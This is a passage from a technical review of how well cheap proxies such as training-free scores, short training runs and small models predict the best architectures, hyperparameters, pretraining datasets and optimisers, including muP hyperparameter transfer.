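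Synflow's loss is much larger than its correlation with accuracy would predict. Yang and colleagues measured a Spearman correlation of 0.75 on ImageNet16-120, which in the normal model implies an expected regret of about 12% of the range of scores. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so the range is at most 47.3 points and synflow's regret is at least 45% of it, nearly four times the expected value.

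The gap between the chosen network and the best one is much smaller on some tasks. On a benchmark of 4,096 networks that label each part of a picture, the network with the highest synflow score reaches 94.46, and the best network reaches 94.61.

Li and colleagues also calculated the correlations within the most accurate 5% of networks. The correlation fell sharply for most scores, including parameter count, and they call this a fundamental drawback. But in the normal model, looking only at the top 5% by accuracy is enough to lower a correlation of 0.76 over all networks to 0.40. The accuracy of the network a score ranks first is therefore better evidence of how well the score picks networks.

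### Why so many scores reward size

Many training-free scores largely measure how big a network is. The table gives Krishnakumar and colleagues' correlations between these scores and the number of parameters on two other benchmarks.

| Measure | NAS-Bench-101 | NAS-Bench-301 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| NASWOT | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Zen-score | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Synflow | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| True accuracy | 0.09 | 0.47 |

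All four scores correlate with size more strongly than accuracy does. Synflow grows with size because extra units add paths from input to output and an extra layer adds another set of products to the sum, as in the small example above. In practice, wider layers start with smaller weights, which slows this growth but does not stop it.

The scores give size too much weight, but size is still useful information. Li and colleagues point out that larger networks can represent more complicated functions. Most networks in these benchmarks also have similar depth, so those with more parameters tend to be wider, and wider networks are easier to train.

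Krishnakumar and colleagues tested a correction that divides synflow by the sum of a constant and the number of active operations in the repeated block. On CIFAR-100, the number of operations had a correlation of 0.57 with synflow and 0.35 with accuracy. Reducing synflow's correlation with the number of operations to 0.35 raised its correlation with accuracy from 0.68 to 0.71, but reducing it to zero lowered the correlation with accuracy to 0.64. Choosing the constant to match accuracy's correlation with the number of operations requires full scores for some architectures.

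Giving too much weight to size distorts the top of the ranking most. The largest network in NAS-Bench-201 uses a 3 × 3 convolution, the operation with the most parameters, on all six connections. A better network might use, on some of them, skip connections, which pass their input along unchanged. Skip connections have no parameters, so a ranking by size can never put that network first. On NAS-Bench-301, networks with more skip connections are slightly more accurate on average, but they have lower synflow scores, Zen-scores and FLOPs.

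### Better rankings that pick the same network

By September 2026, the best training-free scores ranked the networks in NAS-Bench-201 much more accurately than earlier scores had, but the networks they ranked first were hardly any better. Yang and colleagues compared 19 existing methods with two of their own. They calculated correlations over all 15,625 networks, then used each method to pick one network from each of five random samples of 3,000. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-100, where the best networks in the five samples had an average accuracy of 73.37%.

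| Method | Spearman's rho | Accuracy of pick | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.73 | 70.73% | 2.64 |
| Synflow | 0.76 | 71.47% | 1.90 |
| T-CET | 0.79 | 72.12% | 1.25 |
| SWAP | 0.87 | 70.73% | 2.64 |
| AZ-NAS | 0.90 | 69.99% | 3.38 |
| CoRA-Rank | 0.93 | 71.09% | 2.28 |
| CoRA-Refine | 0.95 | 73.32% | 0.05 |

All of these methods except CoRA-Refine are training-free. AZ-NAS combines four measures of a network, and CoRA-Rank combines the rankings from five scores. CoRA-Refine starts with the CoRA-Rank ranking and corrects it using short training runs.

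Among the training-free methods, a higher correlation did not lead to a better pick. With only five samples, many of the differences in accuracy could be chance, but the comparison between SWAP and parameter count is clearer. Their picks, and those of three other scores, have the same average accuracy and standard deviation to two decimal places on all three image datasets. All five scores almost certainly rank the same networks first, the largest ones. SWAP ranks the rest of the benchmark much better than parameter count does, but this doesn't improve its top pick.

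Synflow did much better here than in Li and colleagues' comparison, where the network with the highest synflow score in the whole benchmark reached only 62.2%. A random sample of 3,000 networks has a 19% chance of including any particular one, so it usually leaves out the few that synflow overrates most. Differences between the two implementations may also contribute to the gap.

CoRA-Refine trains 1,000 networks for 30 epochs each, which takes as much compute as 150 full training runs. It uses their early results to estimate where CoRA-Rank is wrong and applies the correction to all the networks. This raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95, but it removed almost all the regret.

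The same method can improve the overall ranking but make the final choice worse. On NATS-Bench, the correction raised the average correlation from 0.75 to 0.89, but on CIFAR-100 the accuracy of the top-ranked network fell from 70.12% to 67.60% because the method relied too heavily on one misleading early learning curve. Yang and colleagues avoided this by training a shortlist from CoRA-Rank for 14 epochs and choosing the leader, which reached 70.24%.

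Training-free scores can be more useful as inputs to a predictor than as a final ranking. Krishnakumar and colleagues trained a predictor on 100 networks with known accuracy on CIFAR-100. With only the networks' layouts as inputs, its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with accuracy. Adding the 13 training-free scores raised the correlation to 0.91.

Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun (2026) use a similar predictor in *ZAPS* to decide which networks to train fully. On average, the 200 networks it chose from NAS-Bench-201 included 52 of the true best 100 on CIFAR-10 and 66 on CIFAR-100, while a random 200 would include about one. They initially selected which scores to use from the true accuracies of the whole benchmark, which a real search would not have. However, using scores selected on a different image dataset changed the result by at most about 5 networks.

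### Short runs in hyperparameter search

The evidence for short or reduced training is stronger when the candidates are hyperparameter settings. Huang and Li (2023), in *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models*, evaluated grids of settings for decision trees, several tree ensembles, and small image classifiers. They trained the models on all the training data and again on a tenth of it. For most model types, the median Spearman correlation between the two sets of results was above 0.85.

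They also compared the best 10% of settings in the two rankings. The median overlap was above 60%, measured as the number of shared settings divided by the number that appear in either group. Two groups of 100 that share 75 settings contain 125 different settings, and 75/125 is 60%, so their figure corresponds to a top-k overlap above 75%.

In the normal model, a Spearman correlation of 0.85 gives a top-10% overlap of about 63%. The comparison with Huang and Li's figures is rough because both are lower limits on medians, but there is no sign that the reduced runs are especially unreliable near the top. For some datasets, though, the two rankings were very different.

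Huang and Li also found that performance is usually flat around the best setting, so picking the wrong winner often costs little.

### What the results mean for regret

The results for hyperparameters and architectures seem to conflict because they measure different things. Huang and Li report how well the rankings agree, not regret, which is the accuracy lost by choosing from the reduced run's ranking. Suppose the best 10% of settings are all within half a point of the best one. If the reduced run's top 10% overlaps with that group by 75%, a setting picked from it at random has a 75% chance of a regret of at most half a point. Fully training three such settings leaves less than a 2% chance that all of them are outside the group, if the misses are independent. Regret should therefore usually be small, except on datasets where the reduced run gives a very different ranking.

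The regret is known for architectures, and most of it comes from choosing without any training. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests on NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-100, the network that CoRA-Rank placed first had an accuracy of 71.18%. They then trained each network on a shortlist for 12 epochs and chose the leader. With a budget of 2,400 epochs, which covers 200 networks and equals 12 full runs, the chosen network reached 73.22%, compared with 73.51% for the best network on the shortlist. The short runs reduced the regret from 2.3 points to 0.3. Making the shortlist much longer sometimes led to a worse choice, because the 12-epoch scores also contain errors.

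Short training can also work where training-free scores barely work. For a set of recurrent networks that process language, the best training-free score Yang and colleagues tried had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the final result, while the loss after eight epochs had a correlation of about 0.92.

Choosing with an unreliable score does little harm if all the candidates are good. Yang and colleagues also searched 100,000 designs from DARTS, a widely used set of image classifiers, and fully trained each method's pick five times on CIFAR-10. The pick from AZ-NAS had an average error of 3.11%, no better than the 3.09% of a network chosen at random. The pick from CoRA-Refine had an error of 2.81%, only 0.3 percentage points lower than that of AZ-NAS.

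### How reliability depends on the task

The same kind of short run can be reliable for one task and unreliable for another. In *PriorBand*, a study of hyperparameter search, Mallik, Hvarfner and colleagues (2023) divided 12 benchmarks into two groups. They put a benchmark in the high-correlation group if the ranking after 10% of full training had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.8 with the final ranking.

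Five of the benchmarks use the same seven hyperparameters for the same kind of network and differ only in the dataset. Mallik and colleagues chose them from a collection of 34, deliberately including those with the lowest and highest correlations. A good result for short runs on one dataset therefore does not guarantee a good result on another, even if nothing else changes.

To check their grouping, they compared random search with HyperBand, giving each a budget equal to five full training runs. HyperBand repeatedly trains many settings briefly and continues training only the best ones. Where it was hardly better than random search, they concluded that early scores predicted final scores poorly. They consider the comparison consistent with a threshold of 0.8, but acknowledge that other thresholds are possible.

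Range restriction can lower the correlation here too. In four of the benchmarks, the starting learning rate ranges from 0.00001 to almost 10, so someone searching only between 0.001 and 0.003 should expect short runs of the same length to correlate less with the results of full training.

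## Choosing training data and optimisers for language models from small runs

A team about to train a large language model usually has several candidate datasets, which differ in their text sources and how strictly they were filtered. The team trains a small model on each dataset, ranks the datasets by the small models' scores, and trains the large model on the top-ranked one. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, uses the term "rank invariance" for the assumption behind one such method, that the order at the small size largely holds at the large size.

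A team seldom learns whether it chose well, because it trains only one large model. Even if that model is good, another dataset might have produced a better one. Finding out requires training large models on the rejected datasets too, which takes so much compute that the studies that do this stop at about a billion parameters.

### Twenty-five datasets at fourteen sizes

For DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. They used three random seeds for each combination of size and dataset, for a total of 1,050 runs. A full run used 100 training tokens per parameter. They completed all three runs at the largest size, but stopped the second and third early at smaller sizes to save computation. A dataset's full score is the average accuracy of its three models with 1 billion parameters on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

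Ranking the datasets with 150-million-parameter models put about 80% of pairs in the right order. The number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the compute for a run grows with the square of model size. Each small run therefore uses about 2% as much compute as a full one, and all 25 together use slightly more than half as much as one full run.

A more elaborate method is to train several sizes on each dataset, fit a curve, and extrapolate it to the target size. Magnusson and colleagues first predict a model's loss L from its training computation C, and then its accuracy from the loss:

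L(C) = A/C^α + E,

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

The fit sets all the constants separately for each dataset. Unlike a ranking at one size, it can predict that one dataset will overtake another. But none of the eight versions that Magnusson and colleagues tried made better decisions than a ranking at one size that used the same amount of computation. The fitted trends often crossed, but it was hard to tell real crossings from noise. Extrapolation also multiplies noise, as in the earlier example of crossing curves, and this may have cancelled any advantage.

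The computation needed to predict the ranking varied widely between benchmarks. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models could predict it with about 1/100,000 of the target's computation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the only models that predicted it better than chance were partly trained ones with a billion parameters. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, predictions were not useful below a certain amount of computation and improved steadily above it.

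Some of these failures are floor effects, which a finer score can remove. If one small model gives the correct answer a probability of 20% and another gives it 24%, both may choose a wrong answer and get the same accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues therefore ranked the small models by the average probability of the correct answer, but kept accuracy as the full score. With this change, 0.01% of the target's computation was enough to order more than 80% of pairs correctly on HellaSwag, ARC, the general-knowledge test MMLU and two tests of writing code. On two mathematics tests, the rankings stayed close to chance. When the small runs used more than about a tenth of the target's computation, accuracy tended to be the better guide.

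### What 80% of pairs means for the best of 25

Twenty-five datasets form 300 pairs, so a decision accuracy of 80% means that the small runs order 60 pairs wrongly. With that many mistakes, the small runs could still rank the best dataset first, if all 60 were among the other datasets, but they could also rank the worst one first, which takes only 24 mistakes.

In the normal model, which is a more typical case, a decision accuracy of 80% corresponds to a correlation of 0.81, and the dataset that scores highest on the cheap evaluation is actually the best of 25 about 40% of the time. This is much lower than 80% because the best dataset must outscore every rival, including the closest ones. The cheap evaluation almost never ranks the worst dataset above the best, but it ranks the best above the runner-up only about two times in three. Expected regret is about 10% of the gap between the best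 and worst datasets, so a wrong choice is usually still a good dataset.

Noise in the full scores also limits decision accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues found that when billion-parameter models are trained on the same dataset with different seeds, their accuracy can have a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most benchmarks. Averaging three runs reduces this noise but does not remove it, so some of the 60 mistakes may be near-ties whose order would also reverse in a new set of full runs.

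*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) improves on the 80% with a score computed by feeding each small model worked answers written by a much larger model. The score measures how often the next token of the answer is among the small model's five most likely guesses, with more weight given to common tokens. With models of about 4 million parameters, it ordered more than 85% of the DataDecide pairs correctly, using roughly 1/100,000 of the target's computation. Matching that result with benchmark accuracy takes more than a tenth of the target's computation.

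In the normal model, going from 80% to 85% raises the chance of finding the best of 25 from about 40% to a little over half. The 85% is probably somewhat too high, because Patel and colleagues chose this score from a library of 80 after seeing how each one performed. They also found that no single score was best for every kind of choice.

### Signal and noise

To explain why small models rank datasets well on some benchmarks and badly on others, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, define two quantities. Signal measures how far apart a benchmark puts the models:

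signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score.

Noise measures how much one model's score jumps about near the end of training:

noise = standard deviation over the last few checkpoints / mean score.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, so collecting checkpoints requires no extra training runs. Heineman and colleagues found that the variation between checkpoints correlates strongly with the variation between runs with different seeds.

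Suppose 25 models average 50 points, the best scores 56, the worst scores 44, and scores at the last checkpoints vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. Signal is the gap between best and worst divided by the average, 12/50 = 0.24. Noise is the standard deviation divided by the average, 1/50 = 0.02, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 12. Across benchmarks, this ratio correlated at 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. A useful benchmark needs both a wide spread of scores between models and little variation between checkpoints.

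Changing the score can improve the ratio. Bits-per-byte is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The table compares it with each benchmark's usual score. The ratios are for billion-parameter models, and the decision accuracies measure how well 150-million-parameter models predict the order of the billion-parameter ones.

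| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits-per-byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83% | 95% |
| HumanEval (code) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 60% | 62% |

Part of this improvement comes from changing the target. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy using the same score to rank both the small and the large models, so the 90% for Minerva MATH is for predicting which large model will have the better bits-per-byte, not which will solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues saw the same difference on their mathematics tests, where decision accuracy stayed near chance when the target was accuracy but rose above 80% when the target was the probability of the correct answer.

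SQuAD has a high ratio with both scores, yet the small models' results put only about 60% of pairs in the right order. The ratio compares the differences between models to random variation, so it doesn't measure whether a dataset helps small models more than large ones.

A high signal-to-noise ratio also doesn't mean that a benchmark can separate the leaders, because signal depends only on the best and worst models. In the example with a ratio of 12, if scores are normally distributed, the best of the 25 models should lead the runner-up by about 1.3 points. That is about the size of the noise, since the difference between two single-checkpoint scores has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints reduces this noise without further training. For small models with 60 million parameters, averaging at both the small and large sizes raised decision accuracy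 on the mean of 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%.

### When the learning rate decides the ranking

All the DataDecide models of a given size use the same learning rate, whatever the dataset. Wang and colleagues object that the resulting ranking may hold only for those settings. They therefore built their own test from 23 datasets, including mixtures of sources, well-known public collections, and versions of the same text filtered or deduplicated in different ways. They tuned the large model separately for each dataset, and the project took more than 20,000 training runs.

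A small change in learning rate can reverse which dataset looks better in a small run. In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 125 million parameters on DCLM, a public collection of web text, and on a version with repeated text removed more strictly. They used two similar learning rates, both of which an engineer might reasonably choose. DCLM gave better validation loss and benchmark accuracy at the lower rate, but the stricter version was better on both at the slightly higher rate.

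A single training step shows how this can happen. The step moves the parameters a distance proportional to the learning rate η, against the gradient ∇ℓ of the loss on the training data. A second-order Taylor expansion gives the change in validation loss:

Δℓ_val ≈ −η·(∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ) + (η²/2)·(∇ℓᵀ H ∇ℓ),

where ∇ℓ_val is the gradient of the validation loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The first term is the benefit of moving in a direction that also helps on the validation text. The second comes from the curvature of the loss, and it is a penalty for stepping too far when the loss curves upwards.

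Suppose the product in the first term is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.8 for dataset B, and the product in the second term is 8 for A and 2 for B. With η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0079, so A looks better. With η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.06 and B by 0.07, so B looks better. The order changes at η = 2 × 0.2/6, or about 0.067.

With a small enough learning rate, the first term decides the order. Wang and colleagues found that this order also agreed well with the order of the tuned large models. They therefore recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, or about 0.00001 to 0.000001 for language models. The small models learn much less at these rates, but this doesn't change the order if performance drops by about the same amount for every dataset.

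Three kinds of small model had rank correlations with the tuned large model below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at very small ones. In the normal model, this increase would reduce expected regret from about 12% of the range of full scores to about 4%.

Wang and colleagues also measured screening regret, the gap in validation loss between the best dataset on a small shortlist and the true winner. At standard learning rates, this gap could exceed 0.25. A gap of 0.25 means that the model trained on the shortlisted dataset gives the correct next token about 22% less probability, as a geometric mean over tokens. The gap was consistently smaller with very small learning rates.

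The proof covers only random-feature models, in which training adjusts the output weights and leaves the rest of the network at its random starting values. If such a model is wide enough and the learning rate low enough, two datasets will very probably rank in the same order as they would in an infinitely wide model. The evidence for ordinary networks is experimental, and the largest target had 1 billion parameters, as in DataDecide. Every run also made only one pass over its data. A model whose weights barely change from their starting values probably cannot overfit text that it sees many times, so the method may miss the harm that repetition does in a full run.

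The two studies' results for small models are closer than their conclusions suggest. In the normal model, DataDecide's figure of 80% of pairs ranked correctly corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.8, not far above the correlation of below 0.75 that Wang and colleagues found at standard learning rates. The studies differ mainly in how they define the best dataset. Wang and colleagues' definition suits a team that will tune its large run, while DataDecide's suits one that will reuse a fixed recipe.

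### High correlations between losses

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) report more optimistic results in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. The losses of 57-million-parameter models generally correlated very strongly with those of the largest models, which took 175 times as much computation to train. This held even on tests where the small models answered no better than chance, which supports using loss or probability instead of accuracy in such cases. The correlations were weaker on SQuAD and on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, especially for the smallest models.

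These correlations don't show which dataset is best. Some of the ten datasets came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, while others were selections tailored to particular tasks. A team choosing among five filters for the same web text should expect a lower correlation, because its candidates would differ less from one another (range restriction). The estimate is also imprecise with only ten datasets, so a measured correlation of 0.95 would have a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.99.

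Khaddaj and colleagues also used small models to choose training data for a larger one. They estimated how much each piece of text helps on a target task, then trained their largest model on the most helpful text. The selected text was much better than a random selection whatever the size of the small model. But the benefit started to shrink once the small model's computation fell to about a quarter of the large one's, long before the correlations between losses weakened. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because ranking many pieces of text is harder than ranking ten whole datasets.

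*Olmix* (2026) reports a similarly high correlation for mixtures, which combine the same sources in different proportions. The rank correlation between models with 30 million parameters and billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures was 0.896. In the normal model, this correlation is not quite high enough to find the best of 100 mixtures half the time. However, the loss usually changes smoothly with the proportions, so a mixture close to the best one should have a small regret.

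### Mixtures that repeat scarce text

The mixture that does best in a small run can still be far from the best one for the full run if the small run repeats scarce text less often. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) tested whether shrinking the scarce collection along with the run fixes this. If a collection has n tokens and makes up a share h of a run of T tokens, the run passes over it Th/n times. Dividing both T and n by 16 leaves this number unchanged.

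For example, if a collection of 120 million tokens makes up half of a 9.6-billion-token training run, the run passes over it 40 times. A run one sixteenth as long with the same mix passes over the collection only 2.5 times. Cutting the collection to 7.5 million tokens brings the short run back to 40 passes.

Zhou and colleagues mixed about 117 million tokens of high-quality Wikipedia articles with plentiful web text. They kept the model at 1.17 billion parameters and shortened only the training run. With the whole Wikipedia collection, the share of web text that looked best in runs one sixteenth as long was 0.85 away from the true best share, close to the largest possible error. When they shrank the collection, the error fell to 0.10. With medical abstracts instead of Wikipedia, shrinking the collection reduced the error from 0.70 to 0.15.

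Shrinking the collection does not help at every model size. For a model with 30 million parameters, it raised the error from 0.25 to 0.55. Extrapolating the best mixture from two ordinary short runs of different lengths also worked well for the largest model, with an error of 0.09, but it needed 19% of the full run's tokens instead of about 6%.

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) also found that the best mixture changes with scale. The paper fits a formula to small runs and uses it to predict the best mixture for a model with 700 million parameters. The predicted mixture did better than the best mixture for a model with 200 million parameters.

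### Data choices at larger sizes

Studies with larger target models compare far fewer candidates. *FLUX* (2026) introduces a dataset and compares it with two others at 530 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The datasets rank in the same order at all three sizes, and the new one leads the runner-up by 1.1 points at each of the two smaller sizes. But three datasets form only three pairs, and small runs with a decision accuracy of 80% would order all three pairs correctly at least half the time.

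*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared selections of fine-tuning data on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The two best selections for the smaller model swapped places with the larger one, and the order below them changed more. The selection that had come third fell to fifth, 2.7 points behind the best, while the one that had come fourth rose to third, only 0.16 points behind the best.

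*MergeMix* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to choose a data mixture, then trained a 16-billion-parameter model on that mixture. The larger model did better than the same model trained on a mixture that engineers had tuned by hand. This shows that the chosen mixture was useful, but not that it was the best one for the larger model. Very small models may also be unsuitable for choosing data for difficult skills. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) argues that such models become inaccurate when the goal includes mathematics and code, because they have not trained enough to learn either.

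### Optimiser rankings that change

Teams also use small runs to choose an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters. The standard one is AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter separately. Newer optimisers such as Muon and SOAP treat each layer's weights as a matrix and account for how those weights vary together. Developers have often reported that their new optimisers reach the same loss as AdamW with half the training.

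*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested claims of speedups over AdamW by comparing it with ten other optimisers on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It measured speedup as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the other optimiser needs. No speedup was above 1.4.

Poor tuning explains many of the larger claimed speedups. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made AdamW about twice as fast. A new optimiser could therefore appear twice as fast as AdamW just because its developers had tuned it and not AdamW. Giving every optimiser the same settings is also unfair, because the best weight decay is about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. In another test, doubling the learning rate of SOAP removed its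 advantage over another optimiser, Mars.

The best optimiser also depends on the length of training. Muon was best for runs of up to four times the Chinchilla length, a standard of about 20 tokens per parameter. At eight times the Chinchilla length, SOAP and another matrix-based optimiser, Kron, overtook it. Loss curves for different optimisers can also cross more than once during training as the learning rate falls, so Wen and colleagues advise comparing only finished runs.

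Batch size, the amount of text in each training step, may also affect which optimiser does best. Wen and colleagues mention a parallel study in which Mars did better than Muon, the reverse of their own result. They suggest the main reason is that the other study used much smaller batches, which make the gradients noisier and so favour optimisers that average out the noise.

The speedup of Muon and SOAP over AdamW shrank as models grew, from 1.3–1.4 times for the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon's lower loss no longer led to better benchmark results. After the longest runs, AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon 66.98%. Extrapolating from 16 runs, Wen and colleagues predicted that AdamW would be slightly ahead of Muon at 7 billion parameters.

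### Whether the speedup survives at scale

The shrinking speedup may be a result of tuning. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used similar models but adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for each size with rules designed for each optimiser. Muon, SOAP and the related optimiser Shampoo then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers kept the small model's settings instead, the advantage quickly disappeared.

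Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models from the smaller runs instead of keeping the settings fixed. They checked this prediction with a full search for AdamW but not for Muon, so slightly wrong settings for Muon could account for some of the decline. Small errors matter here because loss falls so slowly with computation. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in estimated computation, which is as large as the entire speedup in question.

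Larger experiments also favoured the newer optimisers. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters, and mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 72 billion, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Muon and SOAP consistently reached a lower loss than AdamW. This is evidence against the prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters, but it is not conclusive, because the batches were far larger than in Wen and colleagues' experiments and AdamW performs poorly with very large batches.

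A lower loss did not mean a better result on every test. With the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon averaged 63.5% on code and AdamW 59.0%, but AdamW led on mathematics by 84.0% to 80.8%. These scores come from one run per optimiser, so noise may explain part of the differences.

Longer training can still change the order among the newer optimisers. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), Muon is about 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast as AdamW over most training lengths. ADANA is slower than Muon in short runs but catches up as runs get longer, so ranking it by short runs would underrate it.

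A small run may not reveal that an optimiser will fail in a larger model. Khona and colleagues found that the standard version of SOAP, which updates some of its statistics only every few steps, became unstable with large batches. In a model with 621 million parameters, the loss fluctuated early in training and then settled, so the run finished normally. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the same instability made training diverge, and the result was much worse than with AdamW. Updating the statistics at every step, using the current gradient, fixed the problem.

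## When the best setting carries over from small models to large ones

A small model can have a much higher loss than a large one and still show which learning rate suits the large one best. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), researchers tuned the training settings on a language model with 40 million parameters and copied them to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model once. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model of the same size trained with GPT-3's published settings. The comparison isn't exact, because the two models also differed in numerical precision and in how they represented word order.

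The candidates here are settings, and each is scored by the small model's loss after training with it. The best setting carries over if the small and large models have their lowest loss at the same setting. A difference in loss between the two models that is the same for every setting doesn't change which setting is best.

### Why the best learning rate changes with width

A network's width is the number of units in each layer. Under the standard parameterisation, the usual rules for setting starting weights and learning rates, the best learning rate depends on width. In one experiment in *Tensor Programs V*, the best rate shifted about tenfold as the width of a small image classifier grew from 256 to 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network worked very badly in the widest.

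A tiny network shows why. It has one input x, n hidden units with input weights U and output weights V, and no nonlinearity, so its output is VᵀUx. The entries of U start with a variance of 1 and those of V with a variance of 1/n, which keeps the initial output about the same size at any width. A step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ is a number that depends on the error. The output becomes

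(VᵀU + θUᵀU + θVᵀV + θ²UᵀV)·x.

UᵀU is a sum of n squares that average 1, so it is about n. One training step on the output weights therefore changes the output by about 256θx at width 256 and 8,192θx at width 8,192. A learning rate of 1/n would keep this change from growing with width. But VᵀV is only about 1, so the same rate would shrink the effect of training the input weights to about θx/n, which is almost nothing in a wide network.

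The maximal update parameterisation, or muP, solves this by giving each layer its own rule for how starting variance and learning rate depend on width. In the tiny network, it lowers the starting variance of V to 1/n² and uses a learning rate of 1/n for V and n for U. UᵀU is about n, so the learning rate of 1/n makes its term about θ. VᵀV is now about 1/n, so the learning rate of n makes its term about θ too. Each layer's update therefore changes the output by about θx at any width.

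The rules differ for Adam, the optimiser AdamW is based on, because it rescales each parameter's step. The table shows how each quantity changes with width.

| Weights | Starting variance, standard | Starting variance, muP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, muP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Constant | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Hidden | 1/n | 1/n | Constant | 1/n |
| Output | 1/n | 1/n² | Constant | 1/n |

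The chooser tunes one base learning rate on a narrow model, and muP's rules convert it for a wider one. If the width grows eightfold, muP divides the hidden layers' rate by eight and leaves the input layer's rate unchanged. In *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), the best base rate for a language model with 0.24 billion parameters was also the best for wider versions with up to 8.02 billion. Under the standard parameterisation, the best rate changed with width.

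### Three gaps

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) defines three gaps between a small model and a large one. Let S(ν) and L(ν) be the final losses of the small and large models with setting ν, and let ν_S and ν_L be the settings that minimise S and L.

- The loss gap, a = |S(ν_S) − L(ν_L)|, is the difference between the two best losses.
- The setting gap, b = |ν_S − ν_L|, is the distance between the two best settings.
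- The transfer gap, c = L(ν_S) − L(ν_L), is the extra loss from using the small model's best setting in the large model.

The transfer gap is the regret from choosing by the small model. In the mathematical definitions, the large model is infinitely wide.

Near its lowest point, a smooth loss curve is roughly quadratic, like the full score near its peak in the earlier discussion of systematic error. If h is the curvature there, the transfer gap is

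c ≈ h·b²/2.

Suppose that h is 2, b is 0.1, and the best losses differ by 0.3. The transfer gap is then 2 × 0.1²/2 = 0.01, one thirtieth of the loss gap. If ν is the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate, the small model's best rate is about 7% off. With b = 0.5, which is an error of about 41% if the rate is too high, the transfer gap would be 0.25, nearly as large as the loss gap.

### When transfer beats direct tuning

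Ghosh and colleagues call transfer fast if c becomes negligible compared with a as the small model gets wider. If a shrinks as n^(−α) and b as n^(−β), then c shrinks as n^(−2β), so transfer is fast when 2β is greater than α. Direct tuning means spending the whole budget on a search at one width, while transfer means searching at a small width and training one larger model. They prove that the condition for fast transfer is also the condition for transfer to beat direct tuning on a large enough budget.

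In one kind of regression, where the setting is a penalty on large weights, they prove that a shrinks as 1/n and b at least as fast, so c shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². If a training run takes computation proportional to n² and b shrinks exactly as 1/n, their formulas imply that 100 times the computation divides the remaining excess loss by about 6 with direct tuning and by 10 with transfer.

*Tensor Programs V* compares tuning a model directly with transferring settings from a smaller one, using translation from German to English. The same amount of computation was enough to try 5 random settings on a 40-million-parameter model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. Over 25 repeats of each search, the median translation score was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with transfer. The lower quartile was 33.62 with direct tuning and 35.27 with transfer, so transfer mainly prevented bad outcomes.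 When both approaches tried the same number of settings, direct tuning did slightly better but used far more computation. Copying settings between models with the standard parameterisation made training diverge.

Fast transfer isn't guaranteed, even with muP. Ghosh and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell whether a point lies inside or outside a sphere in 64 dimensions. The best learning rate kept drifting as the networks got wider, and b shrank only about as fast as the square root of a, so transfer has no advantage in the long run. In another artificial task, the best rate jumped at a width of 8,192, and the best rate for narrower networks was clearly worse for wider ones.

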